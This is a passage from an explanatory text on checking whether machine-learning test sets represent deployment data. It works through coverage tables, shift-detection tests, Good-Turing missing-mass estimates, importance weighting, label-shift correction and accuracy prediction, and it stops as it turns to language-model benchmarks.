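A device maker that has to show its test data are representative can look for gaps before it runs the model. The gaps it can find depend on what it has to compare the test set with. If it has a list of the classes and conditions that matter, it can count the test cases for each. Unlabelled cases from deployment can reveal differences that nobody thought to list. If someone sorts a random sample of those cases into types, the maker can also estimate what share of deployment cases belong to types missing from the sample. The model's errors on the test set can't reveal a kind of case that the test set lacks.

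### Counting cases against a list

A cross-tabulation is a table with a row for each value of one property and a column for each value of another. Each cell holds the number of test cases with that combination, so gaps show up as empty or nearly empty cells.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Their test set has 26,150 images, of which 189 are at grade 3, the second most serious of five grades. They give totals for each grade and each ethnic group, but not for the combinations. If grade 3 were equally common in every group, the combinations would be:

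| Patients | Test images | Expected images at grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 18,251 | 132 |
| White | 2,977 | 22 |
| African descent | 1,979 | 14 |
| Asian | 1,273 | 9 |
| Indian | 1,212 | 9 |
| Native American | 261 | 2 |
| Multiracial | 197 | 1 |

Even this large test set would have only about two grade 3 images from Native American patients, too few to estimate recall. Splitting the images further by sex, image quality (three levels) and other illnesses (present or absent) gives 7 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 420 cells.

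The number of cells, or combinations of property values, is the product of the number of values each property can take, so it grows quickly as properties are added. Ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 cells, and twenty make more than a million. Checking properties two at a time is more practical, because ten yes-or-no properties form 45 pairs with four cells each, or 180 cells in total. However, two-way checks can miss gaps that involve three or more properties, such as a lack of older women photographed in poor light.

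Some cells are empty because the combination they represent hardly ever occurs, not because the test set has a gap. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, divided recordings from body-worn motion sensors by activity (14 kinds), sensor tilt (6) and intensity of movement (3). Data from two people filled 78 of the 252 possible cells. The empty cells include rare combinations, such as intense movement while lying down, as well as real gaps. Only someone who knows the activities can tell the two apart.

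If an outside reference such as a census or patient register gives the true shares, an evaluator can compare the test set with it. Suppose a register puts the shares of A, B and C in the three-class example at 85%, 12% and 3%. A random sample of 1,000 cases would have 850, 120 and 30 of them on average, but the test set has 900, 90 and 10. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

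50²/850 + 30²/120 + 20²/30 = 23.8

With three classes, a random sample gives a chi-squared statistic above 6.0 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the mismatch. A test set of 100 cases with the same lopsided class shares would still pass, because its statistic would be only 2.4.

The reference also has to describe the right population. A census would be the wrong reference for a hospital's patients, who are older and sicker than the residents around it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study which found that American Twitter users differed from the US population in geography, gender and race or ethnicity. They remark that it is easier to show that a sample isn't representative than to prove that it is.

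A coverage sample isn't meant to match the population, so it needs a different measure. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest entropy, −Σ s log s, where s is each category's share of the sample. With natural logarithms, e raised to the entropy gives the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. For the three-class test set, that number is 1.4 out of a maximum of 3. Like any measure based on a list of categories, entropy misses categories that aren't on the list.

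Developers who have no outside reference for the true label shares can sometimes estimate them while labelling their own data. Stollenwerk (2023), in *Text Annotation Handbook*, recommends labelling the test set first and then labelling training data in random batches. As the training set grows, its label shares become a better estimate of the true ones, and developers can compare the test set's shares with this estimate after each batch. If the difference is too big, they can split the data again, but then they must repeat all earlier evaluations. This check finds only gaps caused by chance, since both sets come from the same source.

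### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. It needs no labels, so an evaluator can compare the test inputs with whatever the model has received in use. One such test trains a second model, called a domain classifier:

1. Take equal numbers of test cases and deployment cases, and mark each with the set it came from.
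2. Split each set at random into two halves, and train the domain classifier on the first halves to predict which set a case came from.
3. Let it classify the second halves, and count how often it is right.
4. Compare that count with what coin tosses would give.

If the two sets have the same distribution, the domain classifier can't do better than 50% except by luck. With 500 cases in each set, it trains on 500 and classifies the other 500. Guessing would score between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 95% of such tests, so a score of 56% is evidence of a real difference. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, a 2023 review, describes the trade-off in step 2, where a larger training part gives a better classifier but a larger held-out part gives a more precise measurement of its accuracy.

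A missing kind of case is hard to detect this way if it is rare. Suppose the test set lacks a kind of case that makes up 4% of deployment, but otherwise matches deployment. The best possible classifier would recognise those cases and assign everything else to the test set. It would be right about all the test cases and 4% of the deployment cases, which is 52% overall. In the usual comparison against coin tosses, 52% is statistically significant only with at least about 2,400 held-out cases.

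### Comparing similarities

The kernel test, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), doesn't train a classifier. It starts from a formula, called a kernel, for how similar two cases are. A common choice is:

κ(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / σ )

This is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they get further apart, at a rate set by σ. The test statistic combines three averages:

MMD² = (average κ between two test cases) + (average κ between two deployment cases) − 2 × (average κ between a test case and a deployment case)

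If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages have the same expected value, so the total is close to zero. If the deployment data include a cluster of cases missing from the test set, those cases resemble each other more than they resemble any test case, so the total rises.

To decide whether the total is too large to be due to chance, the evaluator pools all the cases, shuffles them, splits them into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes the total. The p-value is the share of 1,000 such shuffles that give a total at least as large as the original.

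The test compares every pair of cases, so ten times as many cases take a hundred times as long. Distances between raw images also mean little, since moving a picture slightly to one side changes nearly every pixel. Researchers therefore usually compress each image into a short list of features first. Some researchers train the kernel to find differences, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that this requires training a new kernel for every test set.

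A third option, which needs no training and no kernel, is to run the existing model on both sets and compare the distributions of its outputs, one output at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares each pair of distributions by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. A model with ten outputs gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each comparison has to meet a threshold ten times as strict.

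### Which changes did the tests detect?

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered one sample of images in known ways and counted how often each method detected a difference from an unaltered sample. They ran the kernel test on at most 1,000 altered images because it requires a lot of computation.

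| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's outputs, one at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kernel test on compressed images | 43% | 61% | – |
| Kernel test on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | – |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of change. With 1,000 images, the detection rates were:

| Change | Model's outputs | Kernel test on compressed images |
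|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 87% | 100% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 90% | 70% |
| Images removed from one class | 40% | 30% |
| Weak random noise | 10% | 7% |

The third row matters most for finding gaps, and the methods did badly on it. Even with 10,000 images, comparing the model's outputs detected the thinned class only 70% of the time. (These rates combine trials that removed 10%, 50% and all of the class, and the partial removals are harder to detect.)

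For *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran some of the experiments and got similar overall results. With 1,000 images, their kernel test on raw pixels detected the change to one class in 60% of trials on the digits and 27% on the photographs. The test's median result was significant only when the whole class was missing. Each class makes up about a tenth of these collections, so the absence of a class with a 1% share would be far harder for such tests to detect.

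Koch and colleagues got a different ranking of methods on their retinal images. They changed the mix of patients or images and tested a domain classifier, a kernel test with a trained kernel and a comparison of the model's outputs. The domain classifier did best overall. After training on 500 images, it always detected a change in image quality or in the presence of other illnesses in 500 new images. Shifts towards a single small ethnic group were also easy to detect. The classifier needed 2,000 training images to detect a shift to only Latin American patients, who already made up about 70% of the data, and the other two methods missed this shift.

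The rankings probably differ in part because the studies had different numbers of training images. Rabanser and colleagues trained their domain classifier on half of a sample that was sometimes tiny, while Koch and colleagues trained theirs on hundreds or thousands of separate images.

### When a test finds no difference

Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. When Koch and colleagues changed the mix of men and women, a domain classifier trained on 1,000 images reported a difference in 4% to 8% of trials, about as often as it would have if nothing had changed. With 30,000 training images, it detected the same change 79% of the time. Replacing their large network with a shallow one cut the detection rate for a change in image quality from 100% to 18%.

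No test on the inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift, which changes only the correct answers. Pullu and colleagues studied 20 artificial data streams, in five families, with changes of this kind and gave the tests both the inputs and the labels. Tests that compared all columns together detected the change in all five families. Most tests that compared one column at a time missed it in four of the five, because only the relation between the columns had changed.

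Developers can find out how far to trust a negative result by removing a known class from a copy of the test set and running the comparison again. If the comparison still finds no gap, the earlier negative result was no evidence that the test set has every class.

### When a test finds a difference

With enough cases, a statistical test will detect differences that have no effect on the model. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which most researchers treat as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference didn't harm the classifier's accuracy. Neither did a more obvious one in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of objects on a turntable, where the two samples showed the objects from opposite sides.

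The reverse can happen too. Koch and colleagues' model had the same recall, 66%, on men and women with disease serious enough for referral, so the change that was hardest to detect hardly mattered. Its recall did differ between ethnic groups, from 50% for Native American patients to 79% for Indian patients. (The 50% probably comes from only about 37 images with such disease, so its Wilson interval is roughly 35% to 65%.)

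Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used two chest X-ray models to show that a change can be detectable without being harmful. They altered each model's internal features only in directions that its final layer ignores, so its outputs stayed the same. A kernel test on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while the same test on the outputs never did. When they altered the images themselves, for example by blurring or darkening them, the feature test raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output test 52%.

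They also tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score, the average squared error of a model's probabilities. The best predictor was how far the average output probability had moved. Neither measure based on features did better than always guessing the average harm. But a feature-based measure ranked first for predicting two other measures of harm, including the loss of ROC area, so an evaluator can't treat stable outputs as proof that the model is safe.

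Careless sampling can also cause false alarms. Pullu and colleagues tested five methods on 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after changing an artificial label in some stretches. Three of the methods flagged at least 98% of the unchanged stretches. Pullu and colleagues attribute one method's false alarms to columns that act like identification numbers, combined with using the first rows of a table as the reference instead of a random sample. After they set its threshold using unchanged data, a faster version of the kernel test had a false alarm rate of 3.2% and detected 80.4% of the stretches with strong changes, but it was unreliable when fewer than 0.6% of the labels had been changed.

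An alarm is therefore a reason to look at the cases, and the domain classifier can list the deployment cases least like the test set. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling some of these and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this separated harmful changes from harmless ones with a small fraction of the labels needed for a full test. The detector in *Failing Conceptually* (2021) instead ranks concepts that people can understand, such as shape or colour, by how much they have changed. It detected changes at least as well as comparing the model's outputs did.

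### Estimating what a sample has missed

A random sample of deployment cases also carries information about the kinds of case it doesn't contain. Suppose someone sorts 200 such cases into types, and 12 of the types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears the name of Alan Turing, puts the missing mass at the number of types seen once, f1, divided by the number of cases, n:

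missing mass ≈ f1 / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

About 6% of future cases should belong to types that the sample missed.

If one case is removed from the sample of 200, its type is missing from the other 199 only if no other case has that type. This is true of 12 of the 200 cases, so a sample of 199 would have failed to cover the next case about 6% of the time.

The algebra gives the same result. If a type has probability p, a sample of n independent cases misses it with probability (1 − p)^n and contains it exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding up over all types:

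expected missing mass after n cases = Σ p(1 − p)^n

expected f1 / n = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The second line is the expected missing mass after n − 1 cases rather than n, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point here.

Chance is a bigger problem. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large samples the average squared error is about:

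(1/n) × ( 2·f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n) )

Here f2 is the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are five, the typical error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the missing mass could easily be 2% or 10%. Better formulas don't help much. The estimators that Lee and Böhme (2024) found with a search algorithm in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* still had about 80% of Good-Turing's squared error.

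The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the cases into types. If "skin rash" is one type, the sample may have missed almost nothing, but if every combination of rash, body part and age group is a type, it will have missed a lot. The estimate doesn't identify the missing types or show whether the model fails on them.

### Why the estimate fails on a curated test set

The Good-Turing estimate works only if the test cases are independent random draws from deployment. The rebuilt ImageNet test set has exactly ten pictures of each of 1,000 classes. Because no class occurs exactly once, the estimated probability of meeting an unseen class is zero, even though many objects belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The estimate can also be too high. If a developer adds one example of each of fifty rare diseases that a test set lacked, the estimate rises even though coverage has improved.

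For a curated test set, a separate random sample from deployment gives a better estimate and doesn't require Good-Turing. The evaluator counts how many sampled cases belong to types that the test set lacks. If 14 of 200 do, the test set's missing mass is about 7%, with a Wilson interval from 4% to 11%. This estimate is an ordinary proportion and is valid however the developer chose the test cases. Good-Turing is for evaluators who have only one random sample and want to estimate what it missed.

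### Is 95% of deployment a blind spot?

Pal and colleagues extend the idea from types with no cases to types with too few. Their "blind-spot mass" is the total deployment probability of all states (their word for types) with fewer cases in the sample than a chosen threshold. This is useful to know because five cases give little information about recall. With a threshold of five, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions, and they conclude that such thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

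The hospital figure comes from 275 admissions. Pal and colleagues defined a patient's state as the first four characters of the code for the main diagnosis. About 261 admissions (94.9%) belonged to states with fewer than five cases. The other 14 must have belonged to one or two states.

A diagnosis has to account for about 1.8% of admissions to reach five cases in a sample of 275, and few diagnoses are that common when the codes are this specific. The result therefore reflects the size of the sample more than anything about hospitals. In a hospital with 200 equally common diagnoses, a random sample of 275 admissions would give a blind-spot mass of about 99%, and a sample of 2,750 would give about 0.2%. Grouping the 200 diagnoses into ten broad categories would bring the blind-spot mass close to zero even with 275 admissions.

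The admissions aren't a random sample of independent cases either. They come from PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo* (2023), a free demonstration version of a database of patients at one Boston hospital. The demo contains only 100 patients, so the average patient appears almost three times. PhysioNet suggests using it for workshops and for deciding whether the full database suits a study.

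Pal and colleagues present blind-spot mass as a Good-Turing estimate, but they calculated their results from observed shares, which give a state with no cases a probability of zero. With a threshold of one, blind-spot mass is the total probability of states with no cases (the missing mass), so their calculation always gives 0%.

At a threshold of five the mistake makes little difference. The general Good-Turing formula puts the total probability of the states seen exactly k times at (k + 1) × f(k+1) / n, where f(k+1) is the number of states seen k + 1 times. Adding this up for k from 0 to 4 gives:

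( f1 + 2·f2 + 3·f3 + 4·f4 + 5·f5 ) / n

The calculation from observed shares leaves out only the last term. Only 14 admissions belonged to states with five or more cases, so at most one state can have had exactly five, and the corrected figure would be either 94.9% or 96.7%.

The matching result for motion sensors is weaker support than it seems, because Pal and colleagues chose how finely to divide the states in both datasets. The motion data have 1,674 five-second recordings of 12 activities, and each activity with a listed count has at least 122 recordings, far above the threshold. The researchers reached 95% by dividing the recordings much more finely by tilt and movement, and a different division would have given a different figure.

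A model also doesn't necessarily fail on thinly covered states. Pal and colleagues describe a ceiling on accuracy, but their formula is only the average of the accuracies on well-covered and thinly covered states, weighted by each group's share of cases. Suppose the blind-spot mass is 95%, meaning that 95% of cases fall in thinly covered states, and the model is 95% accurate on the rest. Overall accuracy would be 90% if the model were 90% accurate on the thinly covered states, and 52% if it were 50% accurate on them. A model that recognises walking when the sensor tilts by 20 degrees may well recognise it at 25 degrees, even if the sample has no recording with that tilt.

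## Can a skewed test set be corrected by reweighting?

If a test set contains every kind of case that matters but in the wrong proportions, an evaluator can correct its score without collecting new cases. The method is importance weighting, which gives each test case a weight:

weight = (probability of such a case in deployment) / (probability of such a case in the test set)

Reweighted accuracy is the total weight of the cases the model got right, divided by the total weight of all cases. In the earlier three-class example, 60% of deployment cases are in A, 20% in B and 20% in C.

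| Class | Test cases | Share of test set | Share in deployment | Weight per case | Correct | Weight of correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 882 | 588 |
| B | 90 | 9% | 20% | 2.22 | 72 | 160 |
| C | 10 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 3 | 60 |

The last column adds up to 808 out of a total weight of 1,000, which gives the same 80.8% as weighting the three recalls by their shares in deployment.

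The estimate is valid only if the cases within each class resemble those in deployment. Class weights would not have helped with the collapsed lungs, for example, because 80% of the images in that class would still show a chest drain at any weight. The evaluator would have to record which patients had drains and weight by that as well.

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

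effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example this is 1,000² / 4,844, or about 206. The 95% margin on accuracy grows from about 1.3 points to 5.9. (The effective sample size alone would suggest 5.4, because it assumes that results vary equally in every class, and they vary more in class C than in A.)

Class C, whose ten cases carry a fifth of the weight, accounts for 91% of the estimate's variance. One more correct answer among those ten would raise the estimate by two points. Labelling 90 more cases of class C would reduce the margin to 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 if the 90 cases were labelled in the old proportions.

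Suppose classes A, B and C make up 90%, 9% and 1% of deployment cases, and the evaluator can label 1,000 cases. A random sample would contain about ten cases of C, and the margin of error on C's recall would be about 25 points. If the evaluator instead labels 400 cases of A, 300 of B and 300 of C, and weights the results by the deployment shares, that margin shrinks to about 5 points. The margin on overall accuracy stays at about 1.3 points, because the model's results on A vary so little that 400 cases are enough. Oversampling rare cases and weighting them down is therefore better than collecting too few and weighting them up.

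### Known chances of selection

Survey statisticians have long worked this way. If case i had probability π_i of entering the sample, it gets the weight 1/π_i. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of a model's average error in a population of N cases is then:

(1/N) × sum over sampled cases of (error on case i) / π_i

The Hájek estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which makes it steadier when the weights vary a lot. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) tested the Horvitz-Thompson correction on simulated samples that favoured cases with large values, much as a statistics office might oversample firms with high revenue. Without weights, the estimated error was too high for random forests (models that combine many decision trees), but for linear models only when they lacked an important feature. With weights, all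 the estimates were right on average.

Uneven sampling biases a score only if selection is correlated with error, as the vaccine surveys illustrated. Without that correlation, weights are unnecessary, as the linear models show.

Every case must also have some chance of selection, a condition Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) build into their theory in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*. Labelling only keyword search results breaks this condition.

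### Choosing cases by the model's own scores

An evaluator usually doesn't know a case's class before labelling it, so oversampling has to rely on something already known, such as the model's output. Oversampling is most needed when a class is extremely rare. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) gives the example of record linkage, which matches database entries that refer to the same thing. There may be a million or more non-matching pairs for each match, so random sampling would take about a million labels to find one. The paper's method updates the sampling probabilities as labels come in, and its estimates had a lower average error than those of earlier methods with the same number of labels.

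Simpler designs also help, such as sampling from each of several strata (groups that together make up the whole collection) and weighting the results. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes from talks with firms. Only about 7% of paragraphs scored above the model's threshold. In a simulated task with similarly unequal classes, the researchers drew 60 cases from each of ten strata and weighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the variance of estimated recall was almost three times smaller than with random sampling.

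Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratified sampling with a preference for cases the model seemed likely to get wrong. They measured efficiency as the ratio of random sampling's average squared error to their method's. By this measure, on MNIST, where the model misclassified only 1% of the digits, 100 labels chosen this way were equivalent to about 900 random ones. The gains elsewhere were smaller.

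| Dataset | Model's error rate | Labels | Efficiency, likely errors preferred | Efficiency, with strata as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Small set of digits | 3.8% | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.8% | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

Adding strata lowered efficiency on the small set of digits. One likely reason is that the combined method gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, which leaves fewer for the strata with the most errors.

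On the breast cancer data, favoring cases the model was likely to get wrong worked slightly worse than sampling at random. This method does poorly when a model is confidently wrong, because those errors are rarely selected. A case with a twentieth of its normal chance of selection has a weight of 20, so in a sample of 100, one such error adds 20 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Most samples would contain no such case and give an estimate that is too low. Stratified sampling reduces this problem because it guarantees some labels in every part of the data.

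### Estimating class shares without labels

Weights require the class shares in deployment, which the evaluator may not know. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed. If only the share with pneumonia has changed, the model's recall r and specificity s are still what the test set showed. The share of cases it flags then depends only on the prevalence π:

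flagged rate = πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)

Solving for π gives:

π = ( flagged rate − (1 − s) ) / ( r + s − 1 )

If a model with 90% recall and 95% specificity flags 13.5% of cases in deployment, the prevalence there is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10%. The flagged rate overestimates this by about a third. With the corrected prevalence, the evaluator can calculate that the model's accuracy is 94.5% and that two in three flagged cases are positive, without labelling any new cases.

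With more classes, the evaluator needs the full confusion matrix, which gives the share of each true class that the model assigns to each label. Each label gives one equation and each class has one unknown share, so the system has a unique solution unless the model's predictions fail to distinguish some of the classes. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists were using the same idea in 1966. Lipton and colleagues also give a bound on the error of the estimated weights, which grows with the sum of the squared true weights. That sum is 3 if the shares of three classes haven't changed, but about 405 in the example above.

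A second approach uses the model's probabilities instead of its final labels. Saerens and colleagues introduced it as a form of maximum likelihood estimation, according to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020). The evaluator starts with the old class shares, adjusts each case's probabilities to fit them, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. The method treats the model's probabilities as accurate, so the estimated shares can be wrong if the model is over-confident.

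Small errors in the inputs can cause large errors in the estimated prevalence, which *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) attributes to inverting the confusion matrix. If the true prevalence is 1%, the same model flags 5.85% of cases. An evaluator who believes the specificity is 94% instead of 95% would then estimate a prevalence of −0.2%. Weak models amplify errors more because the divisor r + s − 1 is small. With 60% recall and 50% specificity, a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimated prevalence.

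### When more than the shares has changed

Estimating class shares this way is most reasonable when the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Even then, the mix of cases within a class can change. If a clinic has 10% prevalence but sees mostly early cases, for which recall is 60%, the model will flag 10.5% of its patients and the formula will give a prevalence of 6.5%. The evaluator would then overestimate recall and underestimate how many people are ill.

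The calculation gives little indication of such failures. With 90% recall and 95% specificity, any flagged rate between 5% and 90% corresponds to some possible prevalence, so the result will look plausible whether or not the assumption holds. Tests for shift can't establish whether it holds either, if they show only that the flagged rate has changed. Labelling a small random sample of deployment cases would check the assumption directly.

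The assumption also fails if a new class appears, since Lipton and colleagues require every class in deployment to be in the labelled data. The model can only assign cases of a new disease to existing classes, and the formula counts them as cases of those classes.

### Weighting to match another hospital

Evaluators can also weight by properties other than class. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing patient records, but many publish summaries of their patients, such as average age and the share with a given illness. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, propose using these summaries to estimate how a model would perform at another hospital. A developer weights the patients in the original dataset so that their averages match the other hospital's, then computes the model's score with those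 weights. In a forum post about the method, *Call for collaborators*, they mention applying it to predict which patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, will need surgery within three years.

This takes much less work than external validation, but it corrects only for the properties in the summary. If the other hospital uses a different scanner or records diagnoses differently, the weighted score won't account for those differences. The Facebook vaccine survey's adjustments had the same weakness.

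### Resampled chest X-rays

An evaluator can also resample the test set instead of weighting it, drawing under-represented cases more often and allowing repeats. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* to find out why models produced different results for different racial groups. They trained models on two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, in which more than three-quarters of the scans came from White patients. Black patients were younger on average and had different rates of disease.

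The researchers used a single threshold for all patients, set to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and disease rates. A false positive for "no finding" occurs when the model labels a patient with an abnormality as normal. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

| Measure | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
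|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate for "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate for "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Recall for pleural effusion, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Recall for pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed most of the gap for "no finding" but left the gap in recall for pleural effusion almost unchanged. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the first gap came mainly from differences between the groups of patients, and that the models are worse at finding effusions in Black patients. The second conclusion fits CheXpert better than MIMIC-CXR, where the ROC area for effusion was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, a lower threshold for Black patients could raise their recall to the same level, but would also cause more false alarms.

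Age probably explains much of the change for "no finding", since the models tended to place younger patients closer to the healthy ones. Even if age is the cause, Black patients with an abnormality in the original CheXpert test set were still harmed, because they were more likely to be wrongly classified as normal. The resampled rate helps to explain the harm that the original rate measures.

Resampling also adds no information, yet it shrank the study's confidence interval for recall on "no finding" among Black patients in CheXpert from 80–88% to 80–82%. The original test set had only 312 such images, which implies a margin of at least four points either way, so the narrower interval must come from counting copies as new cases. Resampling can't correct wrong labels either. If doctors misdiagnosed one group more often, those errors remain in the new test set.

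### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases directly, without estimating the class shares. One uses the model's confidence. If the model is right on 90% of labelled cases, the evaluator finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 80% of the new cases exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 80%. Another method uses the agreement between models, described earlier.

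Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true performance, which is 1 if a method ranks the models perfectly and about 0 if it ranks them no better than chance.

| Test data | Confidence method | Agreement method | Average of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
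| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage to the images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Water birds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Ill women, chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.25 |

(The averages make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. One of the ten ranked models in nearly reverse order on many datasets, which would be useful if its sign were flipped. Without it, the average in the first row would be 0.92.)

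The last three rows are subgroups for which a cue in the training data was misleading. Most blond people in the training photographs were women, so models learned to treat a male face as a sign of other hair colours. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that the models then misclassify blond men with high confidence, and that a method relying on confidence will therefore predict high accuracy for this group. To check whether small groups were themselves the problem, the researchers applied five of the methods to single categories of pictures without a strong misleading cue, and found average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

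That comparison used a different dataset and ranked only 30 models on 180 images of blond men, so the exact correlations are uncertain. But the explanation is convincing, and it means these methods are least reliable for the groups that evaluators most need to check. Even a high rank correlation shows only that a method orders models well, and its predicted accuracies could still all be ten points too high. By contrast, labelling 100 random cases from deployment gives an accuracy estimate with a margin of at most ten points, whatever cues the model relies on.

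### When a class has no test cases

The fewer test cases a class has, the more weight each one needs. If the three-class test set had only one case of class C, that case would carry a fifth of the total weight, and the estimated accuracy would be about 95% if the model got it right and 75% if it got it wrong. With no cases of class C, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no case to apply it to.

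Reweighting software may still report an accuracy when a class is missing from the test set. Suppose the missing class makes up 5% of deployment, and the model's accuracy on the other 95%, weighted to match the deployment mix, is 96.4%. The Hájek estimate divides by the sum of the weights in the test set and gives 96.4%, which assumes that the model does as well on the missing class as on the rest. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate divides by the size of the whole population and gives 91.6%, as if the model got every missing case wrong. The same formula gives an error rate of 3.4%, as if the model got every missing case right. The Horvitz-Thompson accuracy and error rate add up to 95% instead of 100% because the missing class contributes to neither.

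The data support only a range. If a share m of deployment cases is missing from the test set and accuracy on the rest is a:

(1 − m)a ≤ overall accuracy ≤ (1 − m)a + m

With these numbers, overall accuracy lies between 91.6% and 96.6%. If the 96.4% comes from 990 equally weighted cases, allowing for chance widens the range to about 90.5% to 97.7%. This wider range is good enough for a buyer who requires 90% accuracy, but not for one who requires 95%. More test cases from the other classes would remove only the part of the range due to chance.

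Artificial cases don't solve the problem either. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's error from a few real cases and many produced by a generative model. The estimates beat earlier methods on simulated and tabular data, but in the paper's theory, their accuracy depends on how closely the generated cases match real ones. The method compares the two only in regions that contain real cases, so it can't check generated examples of a class that nobody has collected.

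Even a few real cases of the missing class can narrow the five-point range for overall accuracy to less than two points. If the model gets 15 of 30 random cases right, the Wilson interval for its recall on that class is 33% to 67%. Overall accuracy then lies between about 93.2% and 94.9%, assuming the accuracy on the other classes is known.

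## Do tests of language models represent real use?

A language model accepts any request that someone can type, so there is no fixed list of classes for a test set to cover. Evaluators have to group requests themselves, usually by topic, language, task or kind of user. A Portuguese nurse's request to simplify a leaflet on insulin, for example, belongs to one group of each kind. Safety evaluators also group cases by kind of failure, such as invented facts or help with a crime. They can't count those cases in advance, because the failure is in the model's answer.

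A benchmark can match real use in one respect but not in another. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions people had asked language models. The benchmarks covered the right subject but concentrated on science and looking up facts, while users wanted practical knowledge and structured explanations. A model's score can also depend on the language of the test. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, report that the model Qwen3-32B scored 63% on an English test of using software tools and 54% on the Russian version.

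As with classes, the overall score depends on the mix of groups in the test. A macro average also depends on how the requests are grouped, so two evaluators who group the same requests differently will get different results without either being wrong.

### How benchmark makers choose their questions

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Its 29 expert reviewers recorded the method or methods each benchmark's makers had used to choose test items.

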